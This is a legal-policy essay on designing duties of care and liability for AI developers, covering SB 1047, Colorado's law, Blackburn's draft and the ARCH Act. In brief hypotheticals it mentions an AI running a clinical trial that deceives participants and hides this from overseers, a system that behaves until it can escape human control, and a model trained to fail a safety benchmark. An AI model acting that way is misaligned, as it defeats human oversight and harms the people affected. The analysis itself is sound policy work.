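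The March draft does not define "harms" or list them in Section 101, so a court could read the word to include anything from a suicide to a bad investment tip. A December 2025 outline, also from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, would have required companies to assess how their products contribute to psychological, physical, financial and exploitative harms. It also had a separate section requiring large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk. The March draft dropped that section but kept a federal testing programme for advanced AI.

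The duty covers a harm only if a reasonable person would agree that the developer could have foreseen it and that the chatbot's "design, development, and operation" were contributing factors. A contributing factor need not be the main cause, which helps a plaintiff whose child was already depressed. But taken literally, the word "and" requires all three activities to have contributed, so a company might argue that its design was at fault but its operation was not. A judge would probably reject this reading, and replacing "and" with "or" would prevent the argument.

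The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the duty and set minimum safeguards. A separate part of the draft, based on the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue over defective AI products. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the harms recognized in that part include property damage, physical injury, financial loss, damage to reputation and psychological anguish. Using the same list in section 101 would make the duty much clearer without narrowing it very far.

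### Colorado's duty on algorithmic discrimination

A duty can also cover a single kind of ordinary harm. In May 2024, Colorado enacted a duty to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination", which roughly means automated decisions that unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race or sex. It applied to developers of "high-risk" systems and to deployers, the businesses that use them. The law firm Alston & Bird describes high-risk systems as ones that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions in areas such as employment, housing, insurance and health care. The duty had no severity threshold, so it would have protected even a single rejected tenant.

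That duty never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed the law with reservations, and legislators tried twice to rewrite it before postponing it to June 30, 2026, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Elon Musk's xAI then sued to block it, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, according to CFO Dive. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies from January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

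The new law requires companies to keep records and to tell consumers when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. It contains no duty of care. The privacy group EPIC considers the duty one of several important protections that Colorado removed.

Colorado's experience is weaker evidence against a broad duty than it looks. Besides imposing the duty, the 2024 law required annual impact assessments, risk-management programmes and reports to the attorney general, and it covered many ordinary employers and landlords as well as technology companies. Critics said these obligations together would stifle innovation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Nobody can tell whether a duty alone, imposed on only a few developers, would have met the same resistance. Because the duty never applied, no court could test whether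 the term was workable.

### Proposals for a chatbot duty of care

Advocates have proposed duties to cover injuries that people already attribute to chatbots. In early 2025 the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for state AI laws, made duty-of-care legislation one of its main priorities. Its co-founder Rob Eleveld argued that AI developers owe the same duty as any other manufacturer, and that this duty would extend to anyone their products harm. The group pointed to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over the February 2024 suicide of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida.

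Two later proposals protect only minors. *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (Nonnecke, 2026) would require companies whose products minors widely use to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Nonnecke argues that lawsuits help clarify the law but come too late for the injured child. In November 2026, her employer, Americans for Responsible Innovation, published a more detailed version, *It's Time for Accountability*, which would bind developers and deployers and require them to demonstrate their care by testing products for risks to minors and publishing the results. The group cites an October review by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy organization, which found that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. A required test could plausibly have found this before release. The testing requirement is the best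 part of the proposal because it gives "reasonable care" some concrete meaning that companies can plan for.

Nonnecke also answers the common objection that a duty would stifle innovation, noting that the American car and toy industries remain large despite decades of safety law. But we can't infer from their size what the rules cost. Federal car-safety law also relies heavily on specific standards for things like seat belts and brakes, so the comparison supports detailed safety rules better than it supports a general duty. Her reply to another common objection, about startups, is more convincing. What is reasonable depends on the circumstances, so a court is unlikely to expect the same precautions from a five-person company as from Google, though the startup would still have to pay a lawyer to make that argument.

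### Choosing between the two

The strongest argument for limiting the duty to catastrophes is that a narrower duty would be easier to administer. The think tank ITIF argues in *AI and Kids’ Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems* (2026) that Blackburn's wording is too vague and that developers would spend money on compliance and legal defence instead of safety. This is a fair criticism of the undefined word "harms", but a less fair one of foreseeability, a test that courts have applied to manufacturers for more than a century.

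Catastrophe thresholds are also harder to apply than they appear. A court can count the deaths and losses after a disaster, but a developer would have to predict before release whether a hypothetical cyberattack would cost $400 million or $600 million, and nobody can do that with any confidence. The short list of dangers does help the developer, who can test whether a model assists with weapons or hacks into computers, whereas no set of tests covers every way a conversation might hurt someone. A drafter could therefore keep the list and lower the thresholds without making the duty much harder to follow.

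The available evidence favours a duty that includes ordinary harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that 86% of children aged 9 to 17 use AI, 24% of them daily. With so many users, researchers can compare products and learn which safeguards work, which they cannot do for AI-assisted pandemics. The true rate of harm is still uncertain, though, because these figures measure use rather than injury, and the claims in a lawsuit are allegations. The lack of past catastrophes is not a good reason to exclude them from the duty, because the people it should have protected would be dead by the time there was enough evidence.

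**The gap for ordinary injuries** is the main drawback of a catastrophe-only duty. In its defence, existing tort law mostly covers these injuries where they are physical, provided the statute preserves existing claims. But a small company may be unable to pay even for a single death. Character.AI, the main defendant in several claims over teenagers' deaths, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

**Effects on speech** are an argument against the broad duty. ITIF warns that under a similar duty in the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on social media and other online services, companies might block useful material about suicide or eating disorders to protect themselves. A duty limited to catastrophes gives AI developers less reason to block useful material, because it mostly concerns weapons and hacking, which few people need to discuss in practical detail.

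**Political support** does not clearly favour either design. After the veto of SB 1047, California passed SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as less strict. SB 53 kept a definition of catastrophe but not the duty. Colorado passed a duty but later dropped it, and the replacement law had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

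Child safety attracts unusual allies. Blackburn's *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the recording industry, bereaved parents, conservative activists and AI-safety groups among her draft's supporters. However, the draft also covers copyright, political bias and data centres, so the music companies may care little about the duty of care. A separate bill on chatbots and minors would be a better test of support for the duty.

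### Three cases

Suppose first that a 15-year-old spends months confiding in a chatbot, which encourages his thoughts of suicide, and he kills himself. None of the catastrophe definitions covers a single death. Under SB 53, even 60 such deaths would not count if each was a separate incident. Section 101 of Blackburn's draft fits the case well, because the boy was a user, the harm was foreseeable after the earlier lawsuits, and the chatbot's design probably contributed to his death. The company would have a defence if it had taken reasonable precautions. The proposals from Nonnecke and Americans for Responsible Innovation would have the same result. Colorado's original duty would not apply, because it covered only discrimination.

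Suppose a criminal follows a model's detailed instructions and shuts down a chain of hospitals, causing $200 million in damage but no deaths. SB 1047 covered attacks of this type, but only if they caused at least $500 million in damage. The developer might still have breached its duty by releasing the model, because a model that can guide a $200 million attack may well be able to guide a larger one. SB 53 would exclude the attack for two reasons, because the damage is too small and because a human was in charge. Section 101 would not cover it either, because the hospitals were not harmed as users of the chatbot. The developer would have owed them a duty of care if they had been using the chatbot themselves when it deleted their records.

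The hospitals would have to rely on the draft's separate product-liability provisions or on ordinary negligence law, under which it is especially hard to recover for a stranger's crime or a partly financial loss. Neither design was written for this case, although it seems far more likely than a billion-dollar disaster. The simplest remedy would be to keep SB 1047's description of cyberattacks and remove its dollar figure, or at least reduce it to a few million.

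Finally, suppose that terrorists use a model's expert help to make a nerve agent and kill 300 people. Legislators wrote the catastrophe definitions for this kind of case, and SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all cover it. The developer could still argue that its model's help was not material or that the same instructions were publicly available. The attack would also meet the definition in SB 3444, but under that bill, meeting the definition could protect the developer from liability.

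Section 101 of Blackburn's draft protects only users, so a developer would owe no duty of care to the victims of terrorists who used its chatbot. Some victims may have used the same chatbot themselves, but it would be absurd for the duty to depend on that. The duty appears to cover every foreseeable harm, yet it leaves out the worst one. Replacing "users" with "any person" would correct this, but unless the draft also defined "harms", developers would owe everyone a duty of care against every kind of foreseeable harm. The drafter would also need to limit what non-users can claim for, perhaps to death, physical injury and property damage.

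A drafter could also write separate rules for the two kinds of harm. According to Fortune (2026), Illinois's SB 3261 would make developers liable when a model causes a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress, and would set up a reporting system for risks to 50 or more people. A drafter could replace the reporting system with a duty of care and keep the rest. But the hospitals would still have only ordinary tort law.

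## How much care the statute demands

A developer whose model helps terrorists make a nerve agent has breached its duty of care only if it took less care than the law demands. Most drafts describe the required care only as "reasonable". Courts have long applied that word to drivers, shipowners and manufacturers, and a developer could expect them to use the same methods in its case.

### The Learned Hand test

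Judge Learned Hand (1947) gave the best-known account of reasonable care in a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 a tug crew accidentally set a barge full of flour adrift in New York harbour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner was partly to blame for leaving nobody aboard. As Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* sets out, Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

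B < P × L

An attendant cost little, and a barge could easily break loose in a harbour crowded with wartime traffic, so the owner had to bear part of the loss.

If a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, P is the size of the reduction. Juries seldom see the formula. They hear that the defendant had to act as a reasonable person would, and the lawyers then argue about the same three quantities.

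### A $20 million precaution

Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on a monitoring system that would prevent one kind of attack, and the attack would cause $10 billion in harm. The break-even probability is $20 million divided by $10 billion, or 1 in 500. A developer that goes without the system is negligent if the chance of the attack is higher than that, but has acted reasonably if the chance is lower, even if the attack then happens.

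At trial, the victims' expert puts the probability at 1%, which makes the expected loss $100 million, five times the cost of the system. The developer's expert puts it at 0.05%, which makes the expected loss $5 million, a quarter of the cost. The verdict depends on which expert the jury believes, and both may be competent. Neither can count past attacks of this kind, because there have been none. They have to multiply four guesses: how many people want to carry out such an attack, how many of them would use this model, how much it would improve their chances, and how often the monitoring would stop them. If each of one expert's guesses is twice as high as the other's, their answers differ by a factor of 16, close to the factor of 20 between 0.05% and 1%.

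The other two quantities are also open to argument. If installing the system delays the model's release and costs the developer $500 million in profit, B rises to $520 million and the break-even probability to 5.2%. A larger loss lowers the break-even probability. If a pandemic killed a million people and the court valued each life at $10 million, the loss would be $10 trillion, and with B at $20 million the break-even probability would be 1 in 500,000. The developer would then have to take almost any precaution that a plaintiff could name, unless it could show that the risk was practically zero.

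### Custom and expert evidence

Courts can avoid some of this arithmetic by asking what similar firms do. In Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung explain that courts applying negligence law to AI developers would draw on precedent and expert scientific opinion, and would generally count a developer's failure to follow industry safety standards against it.

Following industry custom helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners responsible because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few tugs carried them at the time. He reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device. This rule matters for frontier AI because the industry is small. If four or five competing companies all skip an expensive test, their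 custom should not excuse them.

Expert witnesses can tell a jury which tests the developer ran, what a known safeguard would have cost and whether it works. This evidence is useful, but the jury must still guess the probability of harm.

### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

SB 1047's standard became less demanding over several versions in 2024. The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. One way to qualify was to show that the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that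 clearly had no such capability. A developer that made the determination certified it under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

A developer that could not make the determination needed a written safety protocol. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that, if the developer followed it, the model would either have no hazardous capability or have safeguards good enough to prevent critical harm. This standard concerns the result, so a company might do everything its competitors did and still be unable to give the assurance because nobody had a method that worked well enough.

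In April the California Legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer had to judge a model's capabilities before training it to get the exemption, but could only discover them by training it. In June an Assembly committee removed the exemption. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, exempting some models also made little sense in a bill that treated all models of that size as risky.

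The committee made two other changes. The protocol now had to give reasonable assurance that the model would not pose an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which is easier than ruling out a dangerous capability altogether. The new wording also prohibited developers from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. Earlier versions had required developers to "refrain" from release, and the committee worried that this only obliged them to try.

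The last major change came in August, when the bill's author replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin explained on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors that the change was made because models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm. Reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct. If the best available safeguard stopped 90% of attempts to misuse a model, a developer that used it could hardly give reasonable assurance that no catastrophe would follow, but it might well have taken reasonable care.

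A developer that met the duty of care might still have been unable to release its model, because the final text of SB 1047 kept a separate ban on release when there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines this as a risk that a reasonable person "would not find reasonable", which gives little guidance. The difficult question is whether a court should judge the risk by what the developer could have known at the time. If so, the ban adds little to the duty of care. If not, a developer could test a model thoroughly, find nothing, and still break the law because the model turned out to be dangerous. The first reading fits negligence law better. A drafter could secure it by limiting the ban to risks that the developer knew of or would have found through reasonable testing.

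To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the final text from the California Legislature told courts to consider four factors, all "relevant but not conclusive":

1. how good the developer's safety protocol was;
2. how faithfully the developer followed it;
3. how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
4. how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm.

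These factors would have made the jury's job easier, because a company's files contain much better evidence of how it tested a model than of the probability of a catastrophe. The fourth would also have stopped a developer from benefiting from failing to look for danger. The third could have protected an industry whose protocols were all equally poor, but since no factor was conclusive, a court could still have followed *The T.J. Hooper*. The list omits the cost of precautions and the public benefit of the model, so a court would have had to bring those in from ordinary negligence law.

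### Vague duties and over-specified ones

A statute that requires "reasonable care" without further detail leaves a developer to guess how a jury will later judge its choices. It also makes compliance hard to audit. SB 1047 would have required an annual independent audit, which would have covered the duty of care. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests in its protocol. But to certify that the company's care was reasonable, the auditor would have to make the same judgment as a jury, without a trial, and two auditors could easily disagree. In an August 2024 letter to Governor Newsom, Anthropic (2024) warned that this ambiguity might draw audits away from the core safety questions, although it thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

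Detailed rules have the opposite problem. The first version of SB 1047 required non-exempt developers to implement all "covered guidance", which included government guidance, industry best practices and practices commonly recognized by academic or non-profit experts. A developer would have had to follow a recommendation even if it was out of date or conflicted with another. The final text only required developers to "consider" such guidance. Earlier drafts also made developers specify their tests before training began. Calvin notes that testing is often done by trial and error. The August amendments instead required developers to record their tests before release.

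Anthropic (2024) had objected to prescriptive rules in an earlier letter, in July. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that the state might lock the industry into poor practices if it fixed the rules too early. The company has an interest in choosing its own precautions, but the danger is real. Suppose a statute declared a model safe if it failed a fixed set of 500 questions about pathogens. A developer could meet that standard by training its model to answer those questions badly, and the test would miss a model that answered questions poorly but operated laboratory equipment well.

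A drafter can reduce both problems by requiring a few specific precautions as a minimum, keeping the general duty on top of them, and leaving the details to codes and standards that an agency can update. A company that met the minimum would still have to address dangers the list had missed. Anthropic's August 2024 letter suggested that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once industry practices were better established. The two-year mark fell in August 2026.

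### The risk that reasonable care leaves behind

Even a well-drafted duty of care does not make a careful developer pay for harm. Suppose a $20 million precaution would reduce the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.1%. The reduction is worth $40 million, more than the precaution costs, so the developer must take it. The remaining 0.1% chance is an expected loss of $10 million, which the public bears.

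In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Gabriel Weil (2024), who teaches tort law at Touro University, called the bill's precautions "eminently reasonable." His main criticism was that they were unlikely to be enough, because nobody knows how to make highly capable AI systems reliably safe. He thought the bill would lead developers to ask which boxes they had to check rather than what would make their models safe. He also expected breaches to be very hard to prove where no one had yet thought of a better safety strategy. He proposed strict liability to address these problems.

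Weil wrote in May, before the bill adopted "reasonable care", and Anthropic's letters contain a reply to part of his criticism. Anthropic argued in its July letter that a laptop manufacturer can do nothing to stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse. In its view, the developer should therefore have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. According to the August letter, linking liability to the quality of the safety protocol gives companies a reason to find out which risks are foreseeable and how to reduce them. The comparison with other developers strengthens this incentive, because a company that invents a better safeguard raises the standard for the rest.

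This is a good answer to the complaint about checking boxes, since the duty grows as the industry learns. It does not address the $10 million, though. A developer that kept up with best practice would owe nothing if the remaining 0.1% risk materialized. Negligence law produces the same result for drivers, who do not pay for accidents careful driving could not have prevented. The comparison is weaker for AI catastrophes, because nearly everyone who faces the risk of a car accident also benefits from cars and can buy insurance against a typical crash.

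### The Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill

The ARCH Act, a model bill the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, would adopt Weil's preferred standard for catastrophes. According to its findings, frontier AI carries a high risk of grave harm, reasonable care cannot eliminate that risk, and a small number of companies profit from it. The bill therefore classifies developing, training and releasing frontier models as an "abnormally dangerous activity", a tort law category that includes blasting.

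Courts would not necessarily classify AI as abnormally dangerous themselves. Weil cites the test in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. It requires that the activity be uncommon and that it create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Training models of this size is clearly uncommon. Whether the remaining risk is "highly significant" depends on the same probability that makes the Hand test hard to apply, and Weil expects that courts may hesitate to treat software this way. A legislature can settle the question by declaration, as the ARCH Act does.

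A second argument concerns proof. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) maintains that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence about design, training and safety choices is inside the developer's laboratory. Under the bill they would have to show only that:

- the defendant is a frontier developer and the model a frontier model;
- the harm was catastrophic, meaning at least 100 deaths, at least 500 people with substantial injuries or illness, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
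- the model caused the harm;
- the case has a connection to the state, such as a victim who lives there.

Deaths and injuries count together over 12 months, across all of a developer's models. A hundred separate suicides in a year could therefore qualify.

The developer could not defend itself by proving that it took good care or followed industry practice. The bill also rules out the defence that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. The developer could still argue that the harm fell below the thresholds, that something else caused it, or that its own contribution to the model was too remote. If it had published the model's weights, it could also argue that the catastrophe was not reasonably foreseeable.

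Victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering the injury, even if a user agreement limited liability or required arbitration. A state attorney general could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the harm involved critical infrastructure. The bill leaves negligence and other existing claims in place, so victims of smaller accidents would still have the usual remedies.

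The Future of Life Institute's text covers harm "caused by" a model but omits SB 1047's words "materially enabled". This is a surprising weakness, because the institute's own summary gives a model helping terrorists with a bioweapon as an example of what the bill is for. In that case, a developer would surely argue that the terrorists caused the attack. Adding SB 1047's phrase would remove most of the doubt about whether the bill covers such cases.

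Proof under the bill would also be harder than its supporters suggest. Victims would no longer have to show that the developer was careless, but they would have to connect the catastrophe to a particular model, and the records of what users asked it are often on the developer's servers. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to make a model's actions, and the resulting harms, traceable to it. A strict-liability statute needs such a duty at least as much as SB 1047 did.

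### Incentives under the two standards

The earlier precaution shows how each standard affects a developer's choices. It costs $20 million and reduces the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.1%. The table assumes that courts make no mistakes and that a negligent developer pays for the whole catastrophe, up to the value of its assets.

| Developer | Cost of precaution | Expected payout under negligence | Expected payout under strict liability |
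|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay $10 billion, takes the precaution | $20 million | Nothing | $10 million |
| Can pay $10 billion, skips it | Nothing | $50 million | $50 million |
| Can pay $2 billion, takes the precaution | $20 million | Nothing | $2 million |
| Can pay $2 billion, skips it | Nothing | $10 million | $10 million |

The richer developer takes the precaution under both standards, because skipping it would cost $50 million. Strict liability gives the developer no extra reason to take a precaution that a court would already require.

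The standards differ after that. Suppose a $5 million research programme could find a new safeguard that reduced the remaining risk from 0.1% to 0.02%, a reduction worth $8 million. Under strict liability the developer would save that money, so it would fund the research. Under negligence it would save nothing, since a jury is unlikely to blame it for not using a safeguard that did not yet exist. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, considers this the main advantage of strict liability.

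Strict liability may also stop a release. If the model would earn $25 million before these costs, the developer makes $5 million under negligence and loses $5 million under strict liability. Critics fear that the public would then lose useful technology. Weil replies that a product that cannot cover the cost of the harm it causes is usually not worth having, and that the government can reward wider benefits directly through grants, tax credits or prizes. This reply is sound in principle, but a government is unlikely to know when to offer a subsidy. If the model's users would have gained $50 million more than they paid, society is worse off without it.

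Both negligence and strict liability could discourage openness. Ketan Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to deter developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society depends on them to do so. Under negligence, an alarming test result is evidence that the harm was foreseeable. Strict liability holds developers responsible even for risks they didn't know about, which gives them more reason to investigate but not to publish what they find. Ramakrishnan nonetheless offers what The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* describes as a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for tort law's treatment of these models.

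### When the developer cannot pay

The developer with $2 billion skips the precaution under both standards. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof because it can't lose more than it owns. It would pay at most $2 billion for a $10 billion catastrophe, so its expected payout without the precaution is $10 million instead of $50 million. The precaution is worth $40 million to society, but the company saves money by skipping it.

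Strict liability has this problem slightly more than negligence does. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees the developer from all liability, so it is worthwhile for any company with more than $4 billion. Under strict liability, a careful developer must still pay if the catastrophe happens, so the threshold rises to $5 billion. The difference disappears if victims of a careless developer must also prove that the precaution would have prevented their particular catastrophe. Neither standard would do much about disasters too large for any company to pay for. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that such disasters account for most of the expected harm from AI.

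He would use punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, to make developers pay for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive an extra $20 million, and the developer would pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still had the money.

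Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award them at a large multiple of the compensation. Here they would be 200 times the compensation. The jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Weil points out that the jury would at least know how the system had failed, which a regulator deciding in advance would not. He accepts that the method fails if near misses are rare, or if the measures that prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones.

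Compulsory insurance is the other main remedy. If the law made the $2 billion developer buy another $4 billion of cover, the precaution would save the developer and its insurer a combined $24 million under strict liability, more than it costs. The insurer could then offer a lower premium to a developer that took the precaution. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities, and a developer would need either a policy or enough capital to cover itself before it could release the model. Insurers would have no better record of past catastrophes than juries do, but they would be risking their own money on their estimates. The amount they can cover is also limited.

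The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance but capped their liability, leaving the public to bear any losses above the cap. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung suggested the Act as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that regulators know how to make a reactor safe and can require operators to do so, while no equivalent rules exist for frontier models, so a cap would remove developers' reason to look for them.

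The ARCH Act does not require insurance and has no rule on punitive damages for near misses. It would not apply to Weil's clinical trial, because the harm was too small. Its liability starts at around the level of harm that many companies would be unable to pay for. Joint liability helps if another developer in the chain is rich, and the bill also reaches a parent company that manages the developer's AI work. Neither provision helps when a company built its model alone. If legislators want strict liability to change how such a company behaves before a catastrophe, they should add compulsory insurance to the bill.

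Insurance would still not cover the largest disasters. Using an economic model of liability for AI products, Chen et al. find that liability alone cannot produce the best outcome when research could reduce an extreme risk but the company could not pay for the resulting harm. They find that regulation limiting the risk directly can do better. A duty of care can work as this kind of regulation only if someone can enforce it before the harm occurs.

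## Whether to penalise unreasonable risk before anyone is harmed

A developer that carelessly releases a dangerous model is not liable in negligence until the model injures someone. This rule makes sense because tort law's main purpose is compensation, and without an injury there is nothing to compensate. An injury also determines who may sue, and it is usually good evidence that the danger was real. Without this requirement, anyone who disliked a company's safety practices could sue it over risks that might never cause harm.

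Other areas of law penalise risk before anyone is harmed. Police fine speeding drivers who have hit nobody, and workplace-safety inspectors can fine an employer for an unguarded machine before it injures anyone. The case for treating frontier AI the same way rests on how little the law could do after a catastrophe. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, compare AI with nuclear power, where an accident could cost more than the whole industry could pay. They argue that discussion of liability has to begin when the risk becomes visible.

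In its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic took nearly the opposite view. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes and mostly leave them alone until then, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. One advantage, it argued, was that companies sceptical of catastrophic risk could decline to guard against it "at their own peril". But most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Sceptical companies are also the least likely to take precautions voluntarily, and they will not change their minds because they could be sued after a disaster they consider impossible.

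### Bans on release

The most direct tool is a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The final text of California's *SB 1047* also banned using such a model, so a company could not have avoided the ban by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff. This extension was sensible because, as Kierans and colleagues warn, companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. The ban exempted training and "reasonable evaluation". Anthropic had complained that the earlier wording might have stopped outsiders from testing a model until someone had already tested it.

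The developer would have judged the risk itself, without needing anyone's approval in advance, and the attorney general could have challenged that judgment in court. (Some federal proposals would instead let an agency block a release or order corrections.) The California State Assembly's analysis defended the ban, saying it would apply "only in extreme cases". Which cases those were would have depended on what risks courts considered unreasonable.

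A ban is also an expensive precaution. A delay that costs $500 million is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe by at least 5 percentage points. The $20 million monitoring system would need to cut it by only 0.2 points. A drafter could therefore tell courts to halt a release only when no cheaper order would reduce the risk to a reasonable level.

New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 in the original RAISE Act, which prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature's replacement text repealed the article containing the ban and substituted transparency rules. The idea survives only in a finding that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The attorney general can still fine a large developer that has harmed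 nobody, but only for failures such as breaking its own safety framework or making false statements about it. A developer that writes a weak framework and follows it does not violate the rule against breaking its framework, however dangerous its model is.

### How SB 1047's trigger changed in August 2024

California's SB 1047 also provided for fines and injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. In the June 2024 version, the attorney general could seek a fine for any violation, whether or not it had hurt anyone. But an injunction was available only after death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. This was strange because the state could have fined a company over a risk before it could get an injunction to remove the risk.

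The August amendments reversed it. Calvin explained that the bill's author had restricted fines to answer concerns about "premature enforcement" and had brought the rules on injunctions closer to existing California law.

| | June 2024 version | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Fines on developers | For any violation | Only if the violation causes harm or is an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
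| Injunctions | Only after harm or an imminent threat | No such condition |
| Deletion or full shutdown of the model | Named as remedies | Not named, though a court could order any relief it considered appropriate |

The final bill would have allowed fines for a violation that caused one death or damaged one company's servers. That is a much lower threshold than the blogger thezvi described, summarizing the bill as allowing fines if a violation caused critical harm and only injunctions otherwise.

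The state could still have fined a developer early in an emergency, before any harm occurred, because the condition covered "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". A prosecutor might have argued that "imminent" described only "risk", so any threat would do. A court would probably have rejected this reading, because almost any serious violation threatens public safety in some sense, and under it the condition would have excluded very little.

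Before any harm, and without an emergency, the attorney general could have sought:

- an injunction, which according to Calvin is available in California only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury;
- declaratory relief, meaning a ruling that the developer's conduct was unlawful;
- penalties for retaliating against whistleblowers;
- fines, starting at up to $50,000, for some violations by auditors and by companies that rent out large computing clusters.

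The attorney general could also have demanded the unredacted safety protocol and audit report without going to court.

This left an odd gap, because a developer that never wrote a safety protocol would have faced a court order but no fine until its violation hurt someone or created an emergency. It could have waited for the state to sue and then complied, paying little more than legal fees. Anthropic had asked for less enforcement before harm, but its proposal still kept some for companies that failed to publish or implement a protocol or that lied about it. In August, Anthropic described the amended bill as halfway between its own version and the original, though on this point the bill had arguably cut enforcement before harm further than Anthropic asked.

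### What the fine would have cost

The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for any later one. The court would have used average cloud prices at the time of training, so a company that owned its chips could not have argued that it had paid less.

For a model that took $120 million of computing power to train, like the base model in the earlier example, the maximum fine was $12 million for the first violation and $36 million for the next. The calculation excluded spending on salaries and data.

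This formula is easy to apply, but the fine depends little on how dangerous the violation was. A $12 million fine would not persuade a developer to buy a $20 million monitoring system, even if the state caught every violation. The expected first fine would exceed the price of the system only if the model's computing cost more than $200 million, or more than $400 million if the state caught only half of all violations. The fine would also shrink as developers learned to train equally dangerous models more cheaply.

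A fine based on expected harm would be better in theory, but the court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Setting the minimum fine at a multiple of what the developer saved by skipping the precaution would be simpler, because a court can find that amount in the company's budget. At three times the saving, the minimum fine for skipping the $20 million monitoring system would be $60 million, and the developer would do better to buy the system as long as the state caught more than a third of violations.

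### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Weil would use an ordinary lawsuit over a small accident to make the developer pay for a catastrophe that could have happened. According to a commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, courts have to act on near misses because nobody could enforce a judgment after a disaster too large to insure. In Weil's clinical-trial example, the participants would receive their compensation and share another $2 billion, the expected loss from the catastrophe that the system had risked.

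That award makes the developer pay for the full risk only if an accident like the one in the trial was certain to happen. Suppose there was a 1 in 4 chance that the system would cause a small accident that reached a court. When the developer decided whether to use the system, its expected punitive damages were $500 million, a quarter of the risk it was creating for everyone else. To close the gap, the jury would have to award $8 billion. If the chance was 1 in 20, the award would have to be $40 billion, which few companies could pay.

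The proposal's main weakness is that it needs a small accident to happen, and this weakness may be worst for the most capable systems. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* discusses a system that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. Such a system might never cause a small accident.

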